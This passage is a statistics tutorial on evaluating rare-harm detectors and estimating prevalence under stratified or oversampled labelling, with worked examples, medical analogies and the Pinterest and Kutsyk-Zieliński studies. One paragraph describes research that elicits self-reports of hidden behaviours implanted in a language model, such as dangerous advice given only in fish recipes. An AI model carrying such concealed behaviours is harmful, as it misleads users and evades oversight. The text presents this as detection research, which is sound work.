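Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that the best threshold under F1 drifts as events become rarer even when the model stays the same. The proposed replacement uses only recall R and the false positive rate F:

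R / (αF + 1 − α),

where α expresses how much the user minds false alarms. This gives the same answer at any prevalence, but the user then has to choose α with the rarity of the harm in mind. For detector A, the formula prefers the stricter threshold only if α is above 0.98.

### Sampling by a correlated signal

When evaluators sample by a signal, neither the positives nor the negatives they draw are a random sample of their class.

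Each metric is an average over strata. Let R_h and F_h be the detector's recall and false positive rate within stratum h, a_h the share of all positives that belong to that stratum, and b_h the share of all negatives. Then

R = Σ a_h R_h and F = Σ b_h F_h.

The AUC compares pairs of items, so it needs an average over pairs of strata. If A_gh is the chance that a random positive from stratum g scores higher than a random negative from stratum h,

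AUC = Σ_g Σ_h a_g b_h A_gh.

Precision is an average too, of the precision in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of all flagged items.

Random sampling within a stratum leaves R_h, F_h and A_gh as they were. Unequal sampling rates change the shares. If the evaluator labels a fraction f_h of each stratum, a_h becomes a_h f_h / Σ a_j f_j, and the shares of negatives and of flagged items change in the same way. For the equal split of 1,000 labels per stratum, the expected shares are:

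| | High-signal | Low-signal |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A's recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Detector A's false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Share of positives, population | 80% | 20% |
| Share of positives, equal split | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of negatives, population | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Share of negatives, equal split | 49% | 51% |

Recall in the population is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In the sample it is 0.995 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 0.4, or about 0.90. The same calculation for negatives gives a false positive rate of 1.4% in the population and 10.3% in the sample.

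For the AUC, let the four pairwise values be:

| | High-signal negative | Low-signal negative |
|---|---|---|
| High-signal positive | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Low-signal positive | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The 0.45 means that detector A ranks a harmful item without the warning sign below a harmless item with it more often than not. The easiest comparison in the table, between a harmful item with the sign and a harmless item without it, makes up 78% of all harmful-harmless pairs in the population but only 51% in the equal split.

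| Metric | Population | Equal split, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| Precision | 5.5% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The sample makes detector A look better at finding harm and much worse at recognising harmless items. These distortions move the AUC in opposite directions. Changing only the mix of positives would raise it from 0.95 to 0.98, because the positives that detector A handles badly almost disappear. Changing only the mix of negatives would lower it to 0.84. The two changes together give an AUC of 0.89, but a different detector or sampling rate could produce a net increase.

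Under these formulas, a detector with the same recall in every stratum has the same overall recall whatever each stratum's share of the sample. The distortion therefore depends on how much the detector's performance varies with the sampling signal.

### Why detectors that resemble the signal lose out

Detector B ignores the sampling signal. It has a recall of 0.75, a false positive rate of 2% and an AUC of 0.93 in every stratum and between strata. For comparison, the table also treats the signal as a detector that flags every high-signal item.

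| | AUC, population | AUC, equal split | Precision, population | Precision, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.89 | 5.5% | 15% |
| Detector B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.6% | 43% |
| Signal alone | 0.89 | 0.75 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Detector A outperforms detector B on both measures in the population, but the ranking is reversed in the sample. An evaluator who relied on the unweighted scores would choose B, which raises 27 false alarms for every true one, compared with 17 for A.

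The flip happens because half of the sampled negatives carry the warning sign, compared with under 2% of negatives in the population. These harmless items are the most likely to cause false alarms in a detector that relies on the sign. Detector A avoids false alarms on most ordinary traffic because that traffic lacks the sign, but the equal split gives this little weight. If the evaluator labelled only high-signal items, the signal alone would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

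Recall is the exception. There the sample flatters detector A, whose measured lead over B grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

An evaluator can accidentally bias a comparison between an existing classifier and a new one by using the existing classifier's score to draw the sample. The sample then contains many of the old classifier's false alarms and few of the new one's, so an unweighted comparison would favour the new classifier even if it were slightly worse.

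### Matched controls in medicine

Medical researchers produce the same effect deliberately through *matching*, choosing healthy controls who resemble the patients on known risk factors such as age. According to *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, matching makes controls more like patients on everything correlated with the matching factor, so a valid biomarker looks weaker than it is.

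In the invented population, a matched design would combine a random sample of positives with negatives chosen so that 80% of them are high-signal, the same share as among the positives. The signal alone would then have an AUC of exactly 0.5, and detector A's AUC would fall to 0.77.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured this bias in simulations and in data from a study on identifying critically ill patients. Matching made the biomarker look worse on its own, especially if it was highly correlated with the matching factors. Matching also exaggerated how much the biomarker added to those factors, by two to ten times. In some cases, it reversed the ranking of two biomarkers.

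Matching exaggerates a new detector's improvement over the signal, which can mislead anyone testing whether the detector is worth adding to a keyword list. Detector A's AUC is 0.06 higher than the signal's in the population. In the matched set it is 0.27 higher, because matching has removed everything the signal could contribute.

Fan and colleagues' bias correction requires data on the matching factors from the wider population. Medical researchers may not have collected these data, but an evaluator who samples by strata always has them, because the program computed the signal for every item before drawing the sample.

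High-signal negatives can still be a good choice. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, find that matching is often the most efficient way to sample by a known factor, provided that the analysis adjusts for the factor. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, adjust for a factor by averaging the ROC curves from groups of people with the same value of it. They used this method to assess prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer, separately from the effect of age.

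For detector A, the adjustment compares high-signal positives only with high-signal negatives, and low-signal positives only with low-signal negatives. The adjusted AUC is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.81 in the population and 0.80 in the equal split, so oversampling barely affects it. It measures how well the detector separates positives from negatives with the same signal level. Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues propose a similar measure for matched studies in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, arguing that an AUC that ignores the matching doesn't estimate anything about the population of interest.

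### When the negatives are too easy

Selection can also make a detector look too good. In medicine, this happens when researchers recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately instead of testing everyone who arrives with suspicious symptoms. The patients tend to be severe cases, which raises measured recall, and the volunteers unusually healthy, which lowers the measured false positive rate. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues that found such case-control designs overestimated a test's performance threefold. It also warns about AI systems that read medical images, because a set of clear-cut cases leaves out other conditions that can look like the disease.

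A harm evaluation has the same flaw if its positives come from user reports about blatant cases and its negatives from ordinary traffic. If all the positives were high-signal and all the negatives low-signal, detector A would have a measured recall of 0.90, a false positive rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.98, all better than the true figures.

Not every analysis detects the bias. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a genetic test, repeated its calculation without four studies that had recruited control patients not suspected of having the disease. Pooled recall was 0.80 and the pooled false positive rate was 1%, and the paper concluded that excluding the four studies made no material difference. But only five studies remained, so a threefold bias could easily have gone undetected. The 95% interval for the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of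 a positive test in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it) ran from 69 to 1,130.

Researchers can measure the effect by testing the same positives against two kinds of negatives. *Clinical Comparator Dependence of Inflammatory and Hematologic Biomarker Discrimination for Sepsis* did this for 11 blood markers, comparing the same sepsis cases with patients who had no suspected infection and with patients who had a suspected infection but no sepsis. It then computed the difference between the two AUCs for each marker. The two AUCs share their positives, so the test for a difference had to account for their correlation. For detector A's high-signal positives, the equivalent difference is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. A detector with a difference near zero doesn't depend on the warning sign to recognise harmless items.

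### Test sets built from a model's mistakes

Some AI test sets use a model's own errors as the sampling signal. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied AFLite, a filtering method that removes test items that are easy for a chosen "adversary" model. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random portions of the data, drops the items that most of them label correctly, and repeats this until few items are left to drop. The researchers applied it to four language-understanding datasets with 18 different adversaries and tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

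The filtered sets were harder for almost every model. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

The order of the models changed from one adversary to the next. Part of this is probably noise, because scores on the two sentence-comparison datasets had been compressed into a range of about ten points, where a few items can move a model several places. But noise doesn't explain the results when the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model. In those cases the tested model never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several positions. This is a stronger form of the penalty on detector A, because the selection targets one model's mistakes rather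 than a feature the model happens to use.

Datasets of questions that people write to fool a particular model have a similar bias. Phang and colleagues found that the targeted model scored well below chance on two rounds of one such dataset. They advise against using the targeted model to measure a dataset's difficulty and recommend testing a range of models.

Filtering also selected items whose labels people dispute. Five annotators had labelled each item in the two sentence-comparison datasets, and they agreed less about the items that survived filtering by stronger adversaries. Some of these items may be ambiguous and others mislabelled. Oversampling a detector's apparent mistakes in a harm evaluation should have the same effect, because items on which a good detector disagrees with the gold label are more likely than most to be mislabelled. Combining several adversaries could spread the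 penalty more fairly, but Phang and colleagues expect that it would still favour disputed items.

Weighting can't undo this kind of selection, because AFLite gives the easy items no chance of appearing in the final set. An evaluator who kept a random fraction of the easy items and recorded the fraction could still estimate performance on the original data.

### Sampling by the detector's own verdict

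Evaluators often draw equal numbers of items that a detector flagged and items that it didn't. This badly distorts recall but preserves precision, because the labelled flags are a random sample of all flags.

Detector A flags 14,438 items in the population and leaves 985,562 unflagged, including 200 harmful ones. If an evaluator labels 200 items from each group, about 11 of the flagged items will be harmful, which correctly gives a precision of about 5.5%. The unflagged sample will probably contain no harmful items, since the chance of finding any is 4%. The unweighted recall is therefore close to 100% instead of 80%, and the unweighted false positive rate is 49% instead of 1.4%.

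Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used a more complicated version of this design. They built a tool that gets a language model to describe hidden behaviours it learned in training, such as giving dangerous advice only in recipes for fish. An AI judge decided whether each description matched the behaviour. To check the judge, they sampled up to seven responses for each combination of behaviour, reporting method and verdict, for a total of 173. Four people and two AI models rated these responses without seeing the judge's verdict or the reporting method.

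They report precision and recall instead of accuracy, writing that accuracy on such a sample would mostly reflect their sampling choices, while precision is unaffected. Precision is indeed unaffected within one combination of behaviour and method. But they give a pooled precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80 against the human majority. The pooled precision counts rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and the judge's reliability varied a great deal. When raters voted on its positive verdicts, 3 of 29 votes agreed for one behaviour and 28 of 32 for another. Recall depends on the sampling quotas even within a single combination.

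Kutsyk and Zieliński's own corrected figures show how far off the recall can be. For a behaviour in which the model brings up German nationalism, the judge found a match in 3% of the new tool's responses. Weighting the ratings by how common each verdict was raised the estimate to 40%. If that is right, the judge caught at most about 8% of the matching responses in this group. The correction also put the new tool ahead of an older method that the judge had ranked higher. The order did not change for any of the other six behaviours. The 40% is very uncertain because there were only about seven responses per verdict, so each rejected negative verdict stands for dozens of responses.

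Oversampling also affects agreement rates. Akpinar and colleagues compared their AI labels with 2,959 labels from one person and found 92.4% agreement, ranging from 83.1% to 98.9% across the eight behaviours. They state that this figure describes agreement under targeted sampling, not accuracy in the population, and the two can differ substantially. If a labeller were correct on 85% of high-signal items and 99.8% of low-signal ones, accuracy would be 92.4% in a sample split equally between the two and 99.5% in the population. Even 99.5% would be unimpressive in that population, because a labeller who called everything harmless would be correct 99.9% of the time.

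For other collections of conversations, Akpinar and colleagues had people label only flagged items, so they reported precision but not recall. For conversations with a companion chatbot, the annotator labelled 100 flags drawn from two detectors' combined output, without knowing which detector had raised them, and the analysis weighted the results by the sampling design. The simpler detector's precision was 38% on these conversations, compared with 76% on their own test set and 66% on a set of examples involving delusions. Precision is specific to the collection it was measured on because prevalence and the kind of negatives both vary between collections.

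Sampling along the detector's score can save many labels when only precision matters. The algorithm in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Precision-Recall Estimation* (Sabharwal and Xue, 2018) uses the results so far to choose the next threshold, then draws a stratified sample to estimate precision there. On 3.5 million items, it needed estimates at only 18 thresholds, 13 times fewer than the best earlier methods. Its efficiency guarantee is strongest when precision never falls below some fixed level, which is reasonable to assume for a cleaned-up dataset but not for a search through mostly harmless traffic.

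### Weighted estimates

An evaluator who has recorded the inclusion probabilities can correct for the mix. Write y_i = 1 if the gold label of item i is positive and 0 otherwise, d_i = 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, and w_i for its sampling weight. Then

weighted recall = Σ w_i y_i d_i / Σ w_i y_i,

weighted false positive rate = Σ w_i (1 − y_i) d_i / Σ w_i (1 − y_i).

Weighted precision is Σ w_i y_i d_i / Σ w_i d_i. For the AUC, every pair of a sampled positive i and a sampled negative j counts w_i × w_j times:

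weighted AUC = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j I(s_i > s_j) / Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j,

where s is the detector's score and I is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, derives the variance of this estimator and a test for the difference between two detectors scored on the same items. The simulations show that the ordinary unweighted AUC can give invalid results under the same designs. Huang also finds that weights based on the number of items actually drawn from each stratum are more efficient than weights based on the planned probabilities.

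The weights work well for negatives. In a typical equal split, detector A flags 192 high-signal negatives, which represent 3,840 items, and ten low-signal negatives, which represent 9,800. The weighted false positive rate is the correct 1.4%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

They work poorly for positives, because 82% of draws contain no low-signal positives to give weight to.

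| Metric | Population | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Precision | 5.5% | 15% | 5.0% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The two sample columns show a typical draw with 40 high-signal positives and no low-signal ones. Weighting leaves recall at 0.90, and it moves the AUC from too low to too high because it restores the easy negatives but not the difficult positives.

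If the sample contains one low-signal positive, that item has a weight of 980, while the 40 high-signal positives have a combined weight of 800. Weighted recall is then 0.96 if detector A caught the item and 0.40 if it didn't. The standard error of weighted recall is roughly 0.28, compared with 0.05 for unweighted recall. A plain random sample of 2,000 items also has a standard error of 0.28. The equal split therefore estimates the population's recall no more precisely than random sampling, although it finds 20 times as many positives.

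A better allocation helps only a little. The best split of 2,000 labels for this purpose puts about 250 in the high-signal stratum and lowers the standard error to 0.23. A standard error of 0.05 would take about 41,000 labels with the best split and about 64,000 with random sampling.

The evaluator can remove part of the uncertainty without labelling anything by running the detector on the whole population, or on a large random sample if the detector is expensive to run. Detector A flags 1.44% of all items. Since at most 1,000 of the million items are positive, its false positive rate must lie between 1.35% and 1.45%.

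A similar shortcut exists for the AUC. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, show how to estimate it from each item's rank instead of from pairs. Give every item a rank between 0 and 1, the share of the population that scores no higher. Then

AUC = ½ + (average rank of positives) − (average rank of negatives).

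When positives are very rare, the average rank of negatives is almost exactly ½, so the AUC is close to the average rank of the positives. If the detector has scored the whole population, the ranks are known and the only uncertainty comes from which positives are in the sample. This method needs only one weight per item, which is useful in surveys that sample people in clusters, because the chance that two particular people both enter the sample is often unavailable.

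Dey and Zipunnikov applied the weights to a US health survey of 3,069 people aged 50 to 84, of whom 321 died within five years. Without the weights, age predicted death slightly better than minutes of vigorous activity did (an AUC of 0.74 against 0.73). With them, activity predicted slightly better than age (0.78 against 0.77). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data don't establish which is the better predictor. Weighting also changed the AUCs of the five strongest of the six predictors by 0.03 to 0.05. In their simulations, the unweighted AUC became more biased as they oversampled strata where the predictor worked well. When they added outliers, the unweighted AUC was sometimes closer to the true value than the weighted AUC, probably because some outliers had large weights.

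### When to report unweighted or separate results

Results for each stratum don't depend on the sampling rates, so they are the safest to report. From the equal split, an evaluator could report that detector A catches 90% of high-signal positives (±9 percentage points) and flags 20% of high-signal negatives (±2.5) and 1% of low-signal negatives, and mark recall on low-signal positives as "not estimated". This is less misleading than a weighted recall of 0.90, which looks like a figure for the whole population but comes entirely from one stratum. The evaluator should also give the number of positives used to calculate each recall.

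An unweighted figure is fine when selection depended only on true status, or when performance doesn't vary with the signal. It also suits questions about the difficult cases themselves. For example, a team can check whether an update has reduced false alarms on violent fiction by comparing the old and new versions on the same enriched set. If the new version does better on both recall and false positives in every stratum, it is better under any mix of strata. If it improves in one stratum and gets worse in another, which version is better overall depends on the mix, so the team needs weights.

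Weighted figures are for claims about deployment, such as how many alerts reviewers will face or which of two detectors to run on all traffic. But 2,000 labels are too few to choose between detectors A and B. Their weighted false positive rates (1.4% and 2%) differ by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Running both detectors on the whole population would show which raises fewer false alarms without any labels, because A flags 1.4% of items and B flags 2.1%, and nearly all of those flags are false.

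### What leakage adds

The discussion so far has assumed that the gold labels are correct. Sampling weights adjust for which items the evaluator chose, but they don't fix mistakes in the labels.

Suppose labellers read low-signal items carelessly and miss half of the positives there, whether or not detector A flags them. The gold labels then contain 800 high-signal positives and 100 low-signal ones. Detector A flags 720 of the high-signal positives and 40 of the low-signal ones, so its measured recall in the population is 760/900, or 0.84 instead of 0.80. Its AUC rises from 0.95 to 0.96. Both figures rise, although the detector has not changed, because the missed positives come from the group where its recall is lowest.

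The increase is larger if the labellers and the detector miss the same items, as they might if both rely on the warning sign. Detector A misses 120 low-signal positives. If the 100 positives that the labellers miss are all among those 120, A's measured recall is 800/900, or 0.89. Detector B doesn't use the signal, and its measured recall stays at 0.75 if the labellers' misses are unrelated to its own.

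False positives in the gold labels can raise or lower measured recall. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of high-signal negatives as harmful, this adds 384 false positives to the population. If detector A flags these at its usual rate of 20%, its measured recall falls to 0.63, because the cases it correctly does not flag are counted as misses. If it makes the same mistakes as the labellers and flags all 384, its measured recall rises to 0.86 and its measured precision rises from 5.5% to 8.2%.

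Leakage therefore tends to raise the scores of detectors that share the labellers' reliance on the signal, while an unweighted enriched set makes their measured false positive rate worse. These effects should not be expected to cancel out, because they act on different metrics and by unrelated amounts. Once the evaluator applies the weights, only the effect of leakage remains. Correcting for label errors requires a separate estimate of how often labellers are wrong in each stratum.

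In the equal split, the missed low-signal positives would be nearly impossible to notice. The sample contains only 0.2 of them on average, so halving that number changes unweighted recall by about 0.1 percentage points.

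## Estimating prevalence from an oversampled set

With 1,000 labels in each stratum, the invented population yields about 40 positives among 2,000 labelled items. Dividing the positives by the total gives a prevalence of 2%, which is 20 times the true 0.1%. That 2% mostly reflects the sampling rates, so the same 2,000 labels would give 0.9% under the Neyman split and 3.8% under the split of 1,900 and 100.

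### The weighted estimator

The correction computes the share of positives in each stratum separately, then averages the shares according to the strata's true sizes. If x_h of the n_h labelled items in stratum h are positive, and W_h is the stratum's share of the population, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h × x_h/n_h.

For a typical equal split, the estimated prevalence is 0.02 × 40/1,000 + 0.98 × 0/1,000 = 0.08%, the same as adding up the positives' sampling weights.

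Survey statisticians call the general version the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Let π_i be item i's inclusion probability, and let y_i be 1 if the item is positive and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of positives in the population is

Σ y_i/π_i,

summed over the sample. Item i adds y_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly y_i. The argument holds for any signal, good or bad, as long as every π_i is known and above zero.

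The older Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for samples in which the same item can be drawn more than once. If q_i is the item's chance of selection on each of m draws, the estimate is (1/m) Σ y_i/q_i. Suppose each of 2,000 draws is equally likely to come from either stratum. A high-signal item then has q = 1/40,000, and 40 high-signal positives give an estimate of (1/2,000) × 40 × 40,000 = 800 positives, as before. The only difference is that the number of labels per stratum now varies by chance.

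At Pinterest, where prevalence is a share of views, Dobi and colleagues use a ratio of two such estimates:

Σ (C_i y_i/q_i) / Σ (C_i/q_i),

where C_i is the number of views of item i. The ratio is useful for breakdowns whose total number of views isn't in the logs. If the logs do contain the total, only the numerator needs estimating. Ratios can be biased when a few weights dominate. In the simulation that tilted samples towards high risk scores, the average estimate was within 1% of the truth for exponents up to 2, but 7.5% too high at an exponent of 4.

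### Unbiased but unstable

The equal split's standard error is 0.046 percentage points. The low-signal stratum, where the evaluator rarely sees a positive, contributes 93% of the total variance.

The estimates average 0.1% over many samples, but few of them are close to it:

| Low-signal positives in the sample | Share of samples | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.08% |
| One | 17% | 0.18% |
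| Two or more | 2% | 0.28% or more |

The standard error formula uses the true share of positives in each stratum, but the evaluator has only the observed shares. When the low-signal sample contains no positives, its observed share and estimated variance are both zero. The calculated standard error then falls to 0.012 percentage points, about a quarter of the true value, and the 95% interval runs from 0.056% to 0.104%. With one positive in the low-signal sample, the interval runs from below zero to 0.37%. Over many samples, intervals computed this way contain the true prevalence only about two thirds of the time. A sound interval has to include an upper limit on the share of positives in the low-signal stratum, even when every label there is negative.

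Pooling repeated samples reduces the standard error of the estimate. For the equal split, seven independent daily samples would have a combined standard error of 0.017 points. Pinterest compares seven-day averages for this reason. Dobi and colleagues calculate that the smallest relative change such a comparison can reliably detect is about 0.76 times the half-width of a daily interval divided by the prevalence. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, they can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. They regard the formula as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are unrelated. But a labelling model that mislabels a new kind of post will probably do so all week.

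### What label errors do to the estimate

So far the labels have been correct. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f the labeller's false positive rate. The labeller marks a share r of the positives and a share f of the negatives, so measured prevalence is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When θ is small, almost all items are negative and the second term can easily be larger than the first. The relative error is approximately f/θ − (1 − r + f). As θ falls, false positives can inflate the estimate without limit, while missed positives can lower it by at most 100%. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall overstates prevalence by 90%, and one with 50% recall overstates it by 50%. The two kinds of error cancel out when prevalence equals f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for the labeller with 90% recall, and the estimate is too high at any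 prevalence below that.

In a stratified sample, where the errors occur also matters. The table shows several kinds of error applied to the invented population, with labelling otherwise perfect.

| Labelling error | Items marked positive | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.100% |
| 0.1% of low-signal negatives marked positive | 1,980 | 0.198% |
| 2% of high-signal negatives marked positive | 1,384 | 0.138% |
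| Half of low-signal positives missed | 900 | 0.090% |

A false-positive rate of one in a thousand in the low-signal stratum inflates the prevalence estimate more than a rate of one in fifty in the high-signal stratum, because the low-signal stratum has 51 times as many negatives. In the equal split, the smaller rate produces about one false low-signal positive per sample, which has a weight of 980. The sample contains only 0.2 true low-signal positives on average, so about five in six of the items labelled positive in that stratum would be labelling mistakes.

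Having a second person independently label every low-signal positive is therefore worthwhile. If the second labeller also marks one harmless item in a thousand as harmful, and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will mark only one harmless item in a million. If each labeller has 90% recall, requiring both to agree lowers recall to 81%, but at this prevalence that biases the estimate much less than the false positives did. The benefit is smaller if the same ambiguous items mislead both labellers.

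Pinterest's procedures reflect the same asymmetry. Engineers adjust the labelling prompt to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level, and they treat sudden rises in prevalence as suspect. After an alert, the language model labels the same sample again, and policy experts check the positives that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as real. Dobi and colleagues say the false positives are usually borderline posts, not harmless ones, but still count them as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

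Errors in the risk score that guides sampling are less serious. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, the outdated score widened the interval but caused almost no bias, because the weights come from the selection probabilities actually used. Pinterest checks this when it replaces its scoring model by running the old and new scores side by side. So far, the replacements have modestly changed the width of the intervals but not the prevalence estimate.

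### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the labeller's error rates are known, solving the equation for θ recovers the true prevalence:

θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the invented population, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would measure a prevalence of 0.19%. The corrected estimate is (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.1%, which matches the true prevalence.

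In practice, r and f are estimates too. If they come from separate validation samples, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[Var(m) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)².

The recall term is small because it is multiplied by θ², which is tiny. With 100 validated positives, uncertainty about a recall of 90% adds only about 0.003 percentage points to the standard error. Uncertainty about f carries over to the prevalence estimate almost in full. With 1,000 validated negatives and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard error of f is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prevalence.

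People would have to check about 96,000 negatives to reduce that uncertainty to ±20% of the true prevalence. Estimating prevalence directly from a random sample labelled only by people would require the same number of labels. So when the false positive rate is close to the prevalence, the correction saves no human work unless the evaluator can reuse the validation results many times.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction only when f exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the language model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. For a harm measured at 0.1%, the first threshold would be an f of about 0.01%. Showing that a labeller stays below it takes about 30,000 checked negatives with no mistakes.

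The error rates also have to be averages over the whole population. Suppose the labeller marks 2% of high-signal negatives as positive and makes no other mistakes. Across all negatives, f is 0.038%, and the correction works. But among the negatives in the equal split, f is 0.98%, because about half of them are high-signal. Using that figure in the formula gives a prevalence of −0.85%. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation items from the same probability sample and weight them the same way.

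Their comparison of labellers shows how much a curated set can differ from the platform's overall content. They report each labeller's error rates relative to those of a single human reviewer, on examples labelled by policy experts. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the negatives. At that rate across all of Pinterest, false positives would far outnumber true cases of any rare harm. The expert-labelled set probably contains many borderline cases, which makes it useful for choosing a labeller but unsuitable for estimating f.

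### When average error rates aren't enough

Correcting with the right average error rates gives the right overall prevalence even if errors vary between items, but using the same averages to compare groups can give wrong results. In the example with 2% false positives in the high-signal stratum, applying the average false-positive rate, f = 0.038%, to each stratum gives a prevalence of 5.9% for high-signal items instead of 4%, and −0.02% for low-signal items.

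Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found this problem in measurements of whether toxicity increases deeper in a thread of replies. The data were 1.25 million comments on news articles, each labelled by several people. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level according to the language model Claude Haiku 5.5.

The word "you" made the model more likely to flag a comment. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often. Replacing "you" with third-person words removed about two thirds of the false increase.

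Correcting for average error rates made the result worse, raising the slope from 0.93 to 2.02. The correction subtracts the same f at every depth, which leaves the differences between depths unchanged. It then divides by r − f, about 0.46 for this model, which more than doubles the false trend. Yue and Vance then tested 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and pattern, simulating 500 validation samples of 2,000 human labels for each. In 89% of the combinations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the human-labelled result less than 90% of the time, and median coverage was 0%.

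High agreement with people doesn't rule this out either. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as people do could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 on this dataset, depending on where its few mistakes fall. These results concern trends, not a single overall prevalence. They matter when an evaluator compares harm across months, countries or model versions, since a labeller may make different mistakes on each. To compare them safely, the evaluator needs human labels from every group.

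### Checking items by the machine's verdict

The same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate when the evaluator chooses items according to their machine labels. Suppose a language model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate labels the whole invented population. It flags 1,899 items as harmful, of which 900 are, and misses 100 harmful items. The evaluator stratifies the items by the model's labels and has people label 200 of the flagged items and 1,800 of the others.

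The resulting prevalence estimate has a standard error of 0.024 percentage points, compared with 0.040 for Neyman allocation by the original warning sign with the same number of human labels. Here people look for false positives among the flagged items, about half of which are false, instead of among 999,000 negatives. Missed positives remain a weakness, because 83% of such samples contain none of them and the typical estimate is then 0.09%.

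With a numerical score, the evaluator can extend this to many strata by estimating a *calibration curve*, the share of positives at each score. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes the method in two phases. In the calibration phase, people label a sample spread over the range of scores, which gives an estimate of the curve. In the extrapolation phase, the evaluator multiplies the share of positives at each score by the number of items with that score, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of items to estimate the prevalence.

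In one simulation, 20% of 20,000 items were positive. With up to 200 labels from each of ten score bands, the calibrated estimate was 20.4%. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave 39.7%.

The extrapolation phase applies the results to a new dataset without labelling it, which requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. An evaluator can assume a stable calibration curve, so that an item with a given score is as likely to be positive as before. Alternatively, they can assume stable score distributions within each class, with only the proportions of positives and negatives changing. An evaluator who reuses old values of r and f in Rogan-Gladen is making the second assumption.

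Wu and Resnick generated datasets in which one or the other assumption was true and estimated prevalence under both.

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate, stable curve | Estimate, stable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
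| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even under the wrong assumption, the error stayed below eight points with a strong classifier, but it could exceed 60 points with a weak one. All the simulated prevalences were at least 20%, so the table provides little evidence about how well either method works for rare harm.

Suppose that a month later the high-signal stratum of the invented population has grown from 20,000 to 40,000 items out of a million. If the curve is stable, 4% of those 40,000 items and 0.02% of the rest are positive, so prevalence is 0.18%. If the distributions are stable instead, 80% of positives and 1.92% of negatives still carry the signal. For 4% of all items to be high-signal, prevalence must then be (0.04 − 0.0192)/(0.8 − 0.0192), or 2.7%.

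The same change in the signal therefore implies either an 80% or a 27-fold rise in prevalence. Both answers could be wrong, because if a popular film led people to quote violent lines, the signal would become more common while the true prevalence stayed at 0.1%. Only new labels can show which explanation is right.

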